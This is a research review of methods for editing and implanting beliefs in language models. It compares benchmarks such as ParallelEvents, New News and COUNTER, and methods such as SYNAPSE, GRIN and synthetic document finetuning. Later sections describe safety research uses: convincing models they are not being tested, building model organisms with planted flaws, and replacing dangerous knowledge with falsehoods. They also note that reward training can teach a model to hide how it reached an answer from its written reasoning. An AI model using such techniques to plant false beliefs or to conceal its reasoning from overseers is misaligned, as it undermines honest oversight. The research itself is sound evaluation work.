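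Making the second network about 20 times larger and giving it more than seven times as much training data raised the score on familiar material to 98.5%. The score on entirely new material barely rose, to 17.8%. PropMEND seems to learn how to carry through the consequences of particular kinds of facts, and only a little of this helps with other kinds. An editor trained on birthplaces and currencies might therefore do poorly on a football transfer, and worse on ticket revenue.

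### Changed belief or reading comprehension

Prompting does not change the model, so the old answers return when the prompt is removed. Its success may therefore seem irrelevant to belief editing, because GPT-4's answers about Messi would show only that it understood the text it was given.

That is a fair description of some questions, such as which club he now plays for, but not of questions about his league, which the model has to infer. Weight-edited models often fail to make that inference. Just having the edit in its prompt more than doubled the score of the small Llama model in the table above on questions whose answers weren't in the edit.

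Whether this counts as belief depends on what we include in the system. An assistant told about the transfer at the start of every conversation will act in many ways as if it believes the news, and that may be enough to keep it up to date. It isn't enough for a safety researcher who needs a false belief to survive a challenge, because Slocum and colleagues found that prompted claims often don't. That is one reason researchers turned to synthetic document finetuning.

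Prompting is a useful check on what a model can infer. If a model names a player's new league correctly when the transfer is in its prompt but incorrectly after a weight edit, it has the background knowledge and can make the inference, so the fault lies in how the edit stored the event. If it fails both times, little can be learned about the editing method from that question. On PropMEND's hardest test, the model couldn't answer about half of the questions even with the fact in its prompt, so the editor's score on the other half would be a fairer measure.

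## Tests built on invented future events and invented news

A counterfactual edit conflicts with what the model learned about its subject in training, but an edit stating that a typhoon hit Okinawa in 2032 does not, because the training data contains nothing about Okinawa in 2032. Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark, ParallelEvents, from fictional but possible events like this one. These events usually don't contradict what the model has learned, and real news can't leak the answers into its training data.

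Only 0.39% of the entity pairs in ParallelEvents appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with 10.16% in CounterFact and 38.43% in MQuAKE's counterfactual edits. One MQuAKE edit separates the United Kingdom from Europe, which appear together in 120,340 articles. In one of the invented events, South Whittier, a real community, becomes a city. It appears with Los Angeles County in 123 articles.

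The 0.39% figure partly follows from the design, since an invented typhoon can't appear in Wikipedia alongside Japan. It also doesn't measure how much the conflict lowers accuracy. The paper's evidence for that is Llama-3.1-8B's score of 17.86% on questions related to entrenched facts. The main text attributes this score to finetuning, while the appendix attributes it to prompting. Neither gives the natural comparison, which is the score on similar questions about less entrenched facts.

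Avoiding conflict also makes the test narrower. Many of ELKEN's factual questions require a model to drop an old answer without replacing it, but a model that learns about a new typhoon has no old answer to drop. Some invented events do change an old answer, such as an election that produces a new prime minister, but ParallelEvents mostly tests whether a model can add a belief and use it.

### Building a consistent future

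ParallelEvents has 41 event graphs set between 2030 and 2035. Each graph is a network of triples about one event. Some triples give an attribute, such as (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots). Others link two entities, such as (Typhoon Kael, location, Japan), or a cause and its effect, such as the typhoon and the 2032 Okinawa Floods. The events include natural disasters, a British general election, a global economic crisis and the founding of new cities. The largest graph, for the 2034 football World Cup, contains 47,748 new facts about players, coaches, referees and matches.

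For each type of event, the researchers gave a language model the graph of a real example and had it write a fictional one with the same structure. Annotators then checked that each event made sense by itself. For instance, a typhoon's severity had to match its wind speed, and a tournament's winner had to have won the earlier rounds. They also checked events against one another, so that no two disasters happened in the same place at the same time.

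The language model's output needed a lot of correction. The researchers discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events, and they edited 35% of the entities in the accepted ones by hand, mostly to fix duplicate names, impossible dates and broken tournament brackets. Construction took about 350 hours. This effort addresses a problem found in MQuAKE, where a third of the cases in the most widely used subset conflict when testers apply them all together. The researchers can produce a fresh version by moving the dates forward or reshuffling winners and locations.

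There are three types of question:

- Single-hop questions ask for one inserted fact, such as the typhoon's wind speed.
- Multi-hop questions require a chain of facts, 3.06 on average.
- Causal questions ask about a trend or other effect that the graph doesn't contain.

The causal questions are the closest successors to ELKEN's tendency questions. They cover more than 40 kinds of consequence, such as effects on economic activity or social behavior.

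### From a typhoon to insurance premiums

Suppose the Okinawa floods happen in September, and the question is "What happened to home insurance premiums in Okinawa in September 2032?" Like the training questions Zheng and colleagues used, it gives the place, the date and the thing affected, but not the event.

The edited model first has to connect the place and date with Typhoon Kael and the floods. It then has to reason that floods damage homes, damaged homes lead to claims, and insurers who pay many claims tend to raise their prices. The expected answer is that premiums rose because of the flooding. In the paper's notation, the question tests a triple $(e, r, x)$, where $e$ is the event (the flood), $r$ is a type of consequence (its effect on insurance) and $x$ is the resulting trend (the rise in premiums).

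The answer counts as correct if it identifies at least one relevant event and the resulting trend. ELKEN's multiple-choice format would accept "premiums rose" alone, even from a model with no information about the typhoon. Also requiring the event is better because a model that simply predicts higher premiums every year would fail.

### Results with 542 facts

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted 542 facts from 29 events and asked 1,314 questions. Methods that put facts in the prompt averaged 90.86% on single-hop questions but only 32.65% on causal ones, for which the models declined to answer 44.13% of the time. If those averages cover the same runs, the models got about 58% of the causal questions they answered right, so unanswered questions explain much of the low score but not all of it.

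The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages. IKE is a prompt-based method that retrieves stored facts, and SYNAPSE is the training method that Zheng and colleagues propose.

| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.7 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| MEMIT | 11.0 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| IKE, 32 facts in prompt | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 | 64.2 |
| IKE, all 542 facts in prompt | 92.9 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 62.4 |
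| SYNAPSE | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 | 73.7 |
| SYNAPSE, 10 facts in prompt | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 | 79.8 |

Weight editing did very badly, probably because it relies on names the model has already learned, and most names in the test are new. Retrieval methods that follow chains of facts did little better, averaging 17.09% and declining to answer 72.53% of the time.

SYNAPSE's lead over IKE comes entirely from the causal questions. SYNAPSE answered 167 more causal questions correctly than IKE did using 32 facts, but only one more multi-hop question and 43 fewer single-hop questions. With all 542 facts in the prompt, IKE beat SYNAPSE by nine points on multi-hop questions. The case for SYNAPSE as a better way to make a model reason about new events therefore depends on what the causal score measures.

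### Training on articles and preferred answers

In SYNAPSE, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, first wrote news articles about each event from a list of its facts. The articles vary in style and tone, and some report the event as it unfolds while others look back on it. GPT-4.1 then checked each paragraph against the known facts and the other articles, and rewrote about 31% of the paragraphs. The target model trained on the resulting 210 articles, which cover 542 facts in about 235,000 words, by predicting the next word.

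The next stage uses pairs of answers to the same question. The preferred answer reasons step by step to the correct conclusion. The rejected one gives outdated information, makes something up or declines to answer. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

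Here $r(y)$ measures how much more probable the answer $y$ has become since this stage began, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. To protect the model's other abilities, half of the final mixture is general examples unrelated to the events.

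The trained model was weak on exact numbers. Of the questions that IKE got right and SYNAPSE got wrong, 64.47% asked for figures such as a storm's wind speed or the number of people injured. Putting ten retrieved facts in the prompt raised Llama's single-hop score from 87.5% to 98.5% but lowered its causal score from 84.3% to 76.9%. Putting more than 32 facts in IKE's prompt had a similar effect, so a list of facts may lead a model to treat anything not listed as unknown.

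### What the causal score rewards

A causal answer needs only one relevant event and the right trend. It doesn't have to explain the steps between them or estimate the size of the effect. Two language models judged each answer, and people settled the 5.67% of cases where the judges disagreed. A separate check found strong agreement between the judges and a human. This is good evidence that the judges applied the rule consistently, but the rule itself is lenient.

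SYNAPSE also trains the model to give answers in the form the judges look for. In the preferred answers to causal questions, the model infers the disaster from the date and place, connects it to the consequence and ends with a one-sentence summary. In some of the rejected answers, the model declines to respond, so it learns not to decline, as prompted models did on 44% of the causal questions. A fairer comparison would include instructions for the prompted model to give its best guess and name the event behind it.

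The training questions cover different kinds of consequence from the test questions. A model might train on a question about damage to wildlife and be tested on one about insurance. Zheng and colleagues found that only 1.79% of the generated training questions overlapped with test questions. This rules out simple memorization of the question set, but the articles could also supply answers. The prompt for writing them lists community reactions and "plausible future implications" as things GPT-4.1 could include, and the published procedure has no rule against mentioning the consequences in the test. If an article says that premiums rose after the floods, a model trained on it can recall the trend without inferring it.

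The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, support this worry. With 150 facts inserted, a model trained only on the articles scored 84% on causal questions, against 53% for IKE. (Another table gives IKE 30%, but only 53% fits its overall score.) A model trained on just one article per event still answered 60% of the causal questions correctly, but only 11% of the multi-hop ones. A model that poor at combining facts would probably not be so good at working out the economic effects of a flood unless the causal questions were easier or the articles had supplied some of the answers.

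Zheng and colleagues argue that the synthetic text can't explain SYNAPSE's advantage, because baselines finetuned on the same material did no better than IKE. The article-only model did score lower than IKE overall (70.5% against 73.9%), but it scored higher on the causal questions, which are where SYNAPSE has its advantage.

Guessing could also raise scores. In the main experiment, 26 of the 29 events were natural disasters, and most consequences of a disaster are bad. A model that had learned only to name a disaster and predict that things got worse would often be right. The model edited with ROME got 13.4% of the causal questions right, twice its single-hop score, even though the weight-edited models often wrote incoherent answers and failed to learn the events. An undamaged model made to guess might score considerably higher.

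Testing each event alongside its opposite would detect such guesses. A prompt from *NeoQA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark built on fictional news, could supply the pairs. It gives a language model the history of an invented world and a plausible next event, then requests alternatives that contradict that event but still fit the history. For example, the typhoon might hit Okinawa in one version and turn back out to sea in the other. ParallelEvents has a similar pair for its British election, with a close result in one version and a landslide in the other, but it has no opposite versions of its disasters.

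### Questions the model should decline

A model that has learned to talk confidently about 2032 might do so even when it knows nothing relevant. Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote 258 questions that the edited model should decline to answer. Some ask about events that were never inserted, dated in the 2030 to 2035 window or later. Others ask for details of an inserted event that the facts don't include, such as the temperature on the day it happened.

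After training with SYNAPSE on 542 facts, Llama declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 81.0% before. Gemma-3-4B improved from 66.7% to 74.8%, but Olmo-3-7B fell from 77.1% to 65.9%. Llama also answered 84.3% of the causal questions, and the two results together suggest that it doesn't simply attribute everything to a disaster. But SYNAPSE trains on unanswerable questions of the same two types, so the test measures how well the training generalizes to new examples of those types, not how the model would handle other gaps in its knowledge.

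The 150-fact ablations show how misleading the main score would be without the unanswerable questions. The article-only model declined just 1.43% of them. Another version alternated between event examples and general ones at every training step. It scored 89.52% on questions about the inserted events, the highest of all the training schedules, but it declined only 2.86% of the unanswerable questions and made up answers to the rest.

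Training Llama on 100 counterfactual edits from *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* caused a related problem. When the training data included no examples of facts that should stay the same, accuracy on unedited questions fell from 54.13% to 10.04%. Adding such examples brought it back to 52.07%. The model evidently has to be taught which facts an edit should leave unchanged.

Causal questions can be hard to distinguish from unanswerable ones. The facts provided about the floods include neither the temperature that day nor what happened to insurance premiums, yet SYNAPSE trains the model to treat the temperature as unknowable and to state as fact that premiums rose. This distinction makes sense if the premium question is about what was likely, because floods make higher premiums likely but give little indication of the exact temperature. As worded, though, the question is about what happened, so a prompted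 model that replies "the facts provided don't include this" is giving a defensible answer. Such replies may account for some of the 44% of causal questions that prompted models declined. Asking "What probably happened to insurance premiums?" would be a simple improvement.

### Invented news in five subjects

New News, the dataset from Park and colleagues, uses much smaller edits. Each of its 75 items is a sentence or so of invented news with five multiple-choice questions, for 375 questions in total. There are 15 items on each of five topics: mathematics, coding, scientific and historical discoveries, record-breaking achievements, and world events.

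The mathematical items are the cleanest test. In one invented news item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x + y) \cdot y$. The model must then choose the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is $(3 + 4) \cdot 4 = 28$. A model that has learned only that the word relates to addition and multiplication might choose 7 or 12, which are also options. Nothing in the model's earlier training conflicts with the definition, and the news item doesn't contain the number 28.

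Other questions require less reasoning. In one item, Andres Patel has run 100 meters in 9.50 seconds, making him the fastest man in the world, and the model must then name the fastest man in the world. It only has to recall the item, although it must also stop answering Usain Bolt. In another item, Donald Trump has launched a cryptocurrency called $TRUMP. This actually happened in January 2025, so the item works as invented news only for models trained before then. The question is whether a president could plausibly do this, and the correct option includes the fact that Trump already has, which reveals the news to a model that hadn't learned it.

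Park and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters the news either in the prompt or through plain finetuning. Models with 3 billion or more parameters usually answered well when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after finetuning. The two smallest models couldn't reliably draw the conclusions even with the news in the prompt, so their failures after finetuning are weak evidence about the effects of finetuning.

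Training a model on questions and answers it had written itself about the news narrowed the gap. Training on paraphrases of the news did little for the 14-billion-parameter model, which suggests that repetition alone wasn't enough. To answer a question, a model has to write out something that follows from the news, and that inference then becomes training data. When the researchers trained each model on questions written by the others, only capable models given well-written questions learned the news successfully.

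The benefit was larger for mathematics and coding than for discoveries, records and world events, which are more like the transfers and elections in ELKEN. A definition applies the same way every time, so a few worked examples may teach most of its consequences. The consequences of a political event are more varied, and a model's own questions may miss the ones that a tester later asks about.

Finetuning sometimes also made the models worse at using the news in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate on world events without the news in the prompt, but less accurate with it. Longer training often reversed this loss. Testers who use prompting to check what a model can infer therefore have reason to run the check on the original model, because the edit may have damaged that ability.

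Zheng and colleagues tried this kind of training on ParallelEvents. With Llama, it scored 76.7% on single-hop questions, compared with 87.5% for SYNAPSE. It also trailed SYNAPSE on the other question types, especially causal questions. It didn't consistently beat IKE either, so the gap between training on news and reading it remained when the news was a linked set of events.

### Documents that contradict a model's own beliefs

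An invented future event leaves most of a model's old beliefs in place. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) built separate benchmarks for learning something new and for replacing an old belief. The first, BLANK, has 776 real encyclopedia passages about which the base model, Qwen3-4B, had no prior knowledge. The second, COUNTER, has 252 documents that contradict the model's beliefs.

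To make a COUNTER document, the researchers had Qwen write an encyclopedia page on a subject from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the page as if it came from a parallel universe, changing the names, dates and numbers consistently. The changes therefore contradict what Qwen believes, including its mistakes, whereas an edit based on Wikidata may contradict something Qwen never believed.

In one rewritten page, the video game *Resident Evil Village* came out in 2034 as the sequel to *Voidwalker*, from 2029. The correct answer to an inferential question about the gap between the two is five years, while the real games came out four years apart. COUNTER also tests whether old beliefs resurface by sampling five answers to each recall question and counting a failure if the old fact appears in any of them.

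The results are for Qwen3-4B and are percentages. Lower is better in the last column. Self-Tuning is an earlier method that trains the model on questions and other tasks generated from the documents, and GRIN is the method Hou and colleagues propose.

| Method | BLANK: recall | BLANK: inference | COUNTER: recall | COUNTER: inference | Old fact resurfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 89.9 |
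| Document in prompt | 76.5 | 36.6 | 84.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 38.1 |
| GRIN with ordinary finetuning | 27.6 | 9.3 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 31.7 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 24.1 |

GRIN first finetunes the model on simple questions about each sentence, then uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers to broader questions. A model that has never learned a fact will fail every attempt and get no useful signal, so GRIN adds the correct answer to each group of attempts. On BLANK, the model trained with GRIN recalled facts about as well as the one trained with Self-Tuning, but correctly answered more than four times as many inferential questions. Replacing the reinforcement learning with ordinary finetuning on the same questions cut the inferential score from 31.7% to 9.3%, which is good evidence that the type of training mattered as well as the data.

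Hou and colleagues describe a sharp drop in scores from recall to inference as the typical failure of ordinary finetuning. Self-Tuning shows this drop clearly on BLANK but hardly at all on COUNTER, where it scored 35.1% on recall and 30.5% on inference. GRIN also trains the model to write out relevant facts from memory before it answers, so some of its advantage may come from this written step rather than from how the model stored the facts.

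The rate at which old facts resurface is a strict measure because a question fails if any of its five answers includes the old fact. If each answer had an independent 5.3% chance of including it, about 24% of the questions would fail. The rate also needs to be read together with accuracy. A version of GRIN without the added correct answers had nearly the same rate, 24.9%, but recalled only 23.0% of the new facts, so it had often stopped giving the old answer without learning the new one.

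The two benchmarks also differ in how well they work for other models. With no document, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 34.4% of BLANK's inferential questions but only 2.2% of COUNTER's. BLANK's passages are real, so a tester has to filter them again for each new model, whereas COUNTER's details, such as the release date of *Voidwalker*, are invented. In both benchmarks, though, the inferential questions have answers that follow from the document, such as the number of years between two dates. They are closer to the multi-hop questions in ParallelEvents than to a question about what a flood does to insurance premiums.

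## Tests of beliefs implanted by training on synthetic documents

Some models notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so safety researchers sometimes lead a model to believe that it is in ordinary use. They can't create that situation directly, because the model really is in a test. Sutradhar and Roger describe other uses of implanted beliefs. Researchers build "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted flaw, to check whether auditing methods can find it, and they try to remove dangerous knowledge by replacing it with plausible falsehoods.

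The consequences of an implanted belief matter for all of these uses. If a model accepts that it is in ordinary use but still reasons that nobody will receive its emails, its behavior reveals little about what it would do if the recipients were real. If a false belief about one step of a dangerous process conflicts with the rest of the model's knowledge of that process, the model may be able to work out the correct step.

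### How the documents are made

SDF starts from a claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues then follow these steps:

1. They describe a world where the claim is true in several paragraphs, with background, supporting reasoning and possible implications. They call this description the "universe context".
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, and then specific ideas for each type.
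3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then critiques and revises them.
4. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They train the target model to predict all of this text except the marker.

For 40,000 documents, this comes to about 20 million tokens of synthetic text and costs roughly $80 per claim.

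Much like an event description, the universe context settles questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of a year might change, unless something else kept it the same.

The marker and the web pages both made the model less likely to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. One of the false claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous support from advisers to the US drug regulator. A model trained on this claim could mention Relyvrio even when the question was about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Even with both measures, the final models mentioned the subjects of their implanted claims somewhat more often than the unedited model did.

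Variety in the documents mattered most for whether the implanted belief carried its consequences. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in related tasks and reasoning.

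The researchers conclude that variety in the training documents forces the model to integrate the claim into what it already knows. But more varied documents are also more likely to mention the tested consequences, some of which are already in the universe context, so the model may have learned them directly. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could keep one consequence, such as the effect on oven repairs, out of every training document and then ask the model about it.

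### Twenty-four claims and three tests of reach

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicts with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
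| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | A 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed |

The cake claim is in the egregious class. Three tests measure how far such a claim reaches:

- In a practical task, the model might write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe. It passes if it uses 450°F without a reminder.
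- A causal question covers something the claim would directly affect, such as the safety rules about temperature in a commercial bakery.
- A rough numerical estimate depends on the claim only through several steps. The example is a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment.

Slocum and colleagues explain that the budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. This is close to a tendency question, since hotter baking makes higher repair costs likely but does not determine the amount.

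The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible and used the best one. For weight editing, they split each universe context into single facts and installed them with AlphaEdit.

Prompting and SDF both usually led the model to use the claim, including when it answered causal questions and made estimates. The main exception was practical tasks involving egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed on all three tests. It often changed one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and adding more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve the results.

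SDF's success also depended on how plausible a claim was beforehand. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. This may be partly because a model that already favors a false claim will probably still favor it after training.

### What the judge counts as using a claim

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one. Under its instructions, an estimate counts only if it includes specific details from one version, so moving in the direction the false claim implies is not enough.

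The judge can therefore credit a model for mentioning a claim that had no effect on its estimate. Another implanted claim is that financial traders unconsciously favor prices that match Fibonacci ratios. In one test question, the models had to estimate the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programs in the northeastern United States that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest in such programs but estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit ignored the claim and estimated $23.4 million.

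These are single answers, so even the gap between $66 million and $23 million could be due to chance. A better test would collect many estimates before and after the edit and compare them. Comparing estimates would also avoid crediting SDF when it only makes the model mention a subject more often.

The reported rates also depend on which answers the judge leaves out as ambiguous. On causal questions, an answer that mentions neither version normally counts as support for the true one. On estimates, the same answer counts as ambiguous and drops out of the calculation. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 24 rely on 450°F, 6 rely on 350°F and 70 mention no temperature. The two rules would give very different results:

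$$\text{causal questions: } \frac{24}{24+6+70} = 24\%, \qquad \text{estimates: } \frac{24}{24+6} = 80\%$$

A high rate on estimates therefore means that answers that clearly relied on one version usually relied on the false one. It doesn't measure how often the claim entered the model's reasoning at all.

Excluding questions that a model declines to answer can also make an edit look weaker than it was. When asked directly about events after its training data ends, the unedited model declined to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the edited models. Suppose the unedited model answers 50 of 100 questions and favors the false version in 40 of them, while the edited model answers 80 and favors it in 72. The reported rates would be 80% and 90%, a gain of 10 points. As a share of all 100 questions, the rates would be 40% and 72%, a gain of 32 points.

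In most of the false versions of these later events, as in the Assad claim, nothing surprising happened, so the unedited model already favored them. In another false version, President Trump abandons his April 2025 tariff plan before it takes effect. The published list of claims also seems to contain a mistake, because its summary of the 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers matches what really happened. These five events are therefore the weakest evidence that SDF spreads a belief, even though their implanted claims look the most like genuine knowledge.

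### Using a claim and defending it

Prompting led models to apply a claim as widely as SDF did, but they held it less firmly. Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they gave it a passage that repeated the false claim and asked it to identify what was wrong. They also had Claude argue against the claim in a four-turn conversation.

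About 59% of Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. When warned about false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it. When asked to find the error in a passage describing the amendment's success, the SDF model disputed a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

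Most beliefs implanted by SDF survived these challenges, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. A tester who used only physics problems would conclude that the model believed the law.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question their firmly held beliefs, so this result may not apply to future models.

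A model might also use a claim because it is only pretending to believe it. To test this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that the claims were true. It answered direct questions as if they were, but under scrutiny it gave up the claims much more readily than the SDF models did. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it also gave up subtle claims and claims about earlier events much more often than the SDF models. This is good evidence that SDF produces more than the kind of pretending a prompt can induce.

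Documents swayed the models more than arguments did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, the SDF models often abandoned the implanted claim. But a search result supporting the false version swayed the unedited model about as much, so the experiment mostly shows that models accept what they find in a search. A model with web access could therefore lose an implanted belief partway through a safety test.

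Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief in the models' internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use this activity to tell true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified claims implanted by prompting or SDF as true, except the most egregious. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to separate them. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed all the later events and three of the five earlier ones.

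Even if probes can detect an implanted claim, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style.

### A model that believes what its prompt tells it

SDF needs a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim in a special section of its prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

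The claims came from a bank of about 10,000 false facts written by a language model. For each fact used in training, another model wrote up to 500 documents that treated it as true. A training example placed the fact in the special section, followed by one of those documents, and the target model, Qwen3-8B, learned to predict the document but not the fact. The training data also included ordinary questions with the section missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant fact, to keep the model from using facts where they didn't belong.

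The test then uses facts the model never trained on. In one example, the prompt states that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the model has to work out the company's age. The trained model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28. It introduced the founding date with "I remember", although it had only read the date in the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger report a "belief rate", the share of answers that use the fact and never attribute it to the prompt, even in the reasoning beforehand. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The first 100 facts produced most of the gain, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1 on average.

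The belief rate can be low even when the model draws the right consequences. An answer such as "according to the facts provided, Apple is 28 years old" makes the right inference but counts as a failure because it cites the prompt. A smaller experiment reported both how often the model used the fact and how often it did so without citing the prompt. The original model used the fact in 30% of its answers, and did so without citing the prompt in 8%. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, the figures were 57% and 32%. Training therefore made the model more likely to use the fact and, when it did, less likely to cite the prompt.

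The second change may be harder to achieve in larger models. With Qwen3.6-27B, the share of answers that used the fact rose to about 90%, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt. Belief rates were also lower on facts from other sources. On false facts from RippleEdits and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to 0.6 after 4,000. On the researchers' own unseen facts, it rose from 0.54 to 0.76 over the same range.

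As a comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models on one fact each. Their single model did nearly as well as these 25 on causal questions and estimates, except for events dated after its training data ends. It had no information about those events, so it tended to credit the prompt. In Slocum and colleagues' results, by contrast, later events were the easiest claims to implant.

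Some of the estimates required few steps, such as the altitude of Canada's capital if the capital were New York City and stood in the Himalayas. At least one didn't depend on the implanted fact, which was that a telescope had found a planet with oceans orbiting Proxima Centauri. The question was how long a probe would take to get there at a fifth of the speed of light. The star is 4.25 light-years away, so the answer is about 21 years whether or not the planet exists.

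When challenged, the single model did worse than the SDF models. One test used questions that assumed the true fact, so the model had to contradict the user to defend the false one. In another, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. In both tests, prompt-conditioned SDF maintained the false fact better than an ordinary prompt did, but not as well as ordinary SDF.

### Training against the measure

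Sutradhar and Roger added a reinforcement learning stage to stop the model from citing its prompt. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as if the fact were true and never named the prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests.

But the reward is almost the same as the belief rate. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned not to mention the prompt, with no change in how much it believes the fact. Using different questions for training and testing doesn't remove the problem, because a model that learned this would do the same on new questions. The training also covers the model's written reasoning, so that reasoning no longer reliably shows whether the model doubts the fact.

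They therefore also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words it makes more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained models, a false fact in the special section produced about as few of them as a true one.

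This is useful evidence because the reward didn't directly train the internal activity. But it is indirect, since a model that accepts its prompt without checking it might not produce these words either. The trained models also produced fewer of these words for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so training may have made the models less skeptical in general or made the lens less sensitive.

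A model would be less able to pass by staying silent if the measure used only its answers. For example, if the prompt gives a false founding date, the tester can have the model output only the company's age and check whether it matches the false date. This would measure propagation well, but it couldn't distinguish a belief from an assumption the model has adopted for the conversation.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to change whether a model believed it was in a test, so in early experiments they put facts about its situation in the special section. This didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt, partly because the small models they studied often already acted on information in ordinary prompts.

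### Damage to unrelated beliefs

SDF can also change a model's beliefs about things the training documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call one such effect "reality drift". They measured the probability that a model would describe various people, companies and substances as real instead of fictional. When SDF implanted hidden behaviors in Qwen3-14B, this probability rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*.

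Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF disrupts what a model learned in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their remedy, grafting, is to train on the synthetic documents before that stage. They take the original pre-trained model, record how SDF changes its weights, and add that change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta_{\text{SDF}}$$

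They also tested both methods on five false claims. Scores in this table are out of 100. "Separation" is the average probability the model gives to real things being real, minus the average it gives to made-up things being real. "Decisiveness" measures how strongly the model prefers one item to another across many pairs, with 0 meaning that it is equally likely to choose either item in every pair.

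| Measure | Unedited | SDF | SDF, stopped early | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claims | 9.8 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| General ability and tool use | 78.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Separation of real and made-up things | 87.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

Grafting produced slightly weaker belief than full SDF but did much less damage. Early-stopped SDF is the fairer comparison, because it implanted the claims about as strongly as grafting did. It still lost 27 points of separation, compared with about 7 for grafting.

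A marker at the start of each document, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, also helps. With the marker, the models with hidden behaviors gave made-up things an average 27.7% probability of being real, down from 58.8%, but the implanted behavior was also weaker. Prompt-conditioned SDF largely avoids the problem too. Sutradhar and Roger found that their model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while ordinary SDF models lost much of theirs.

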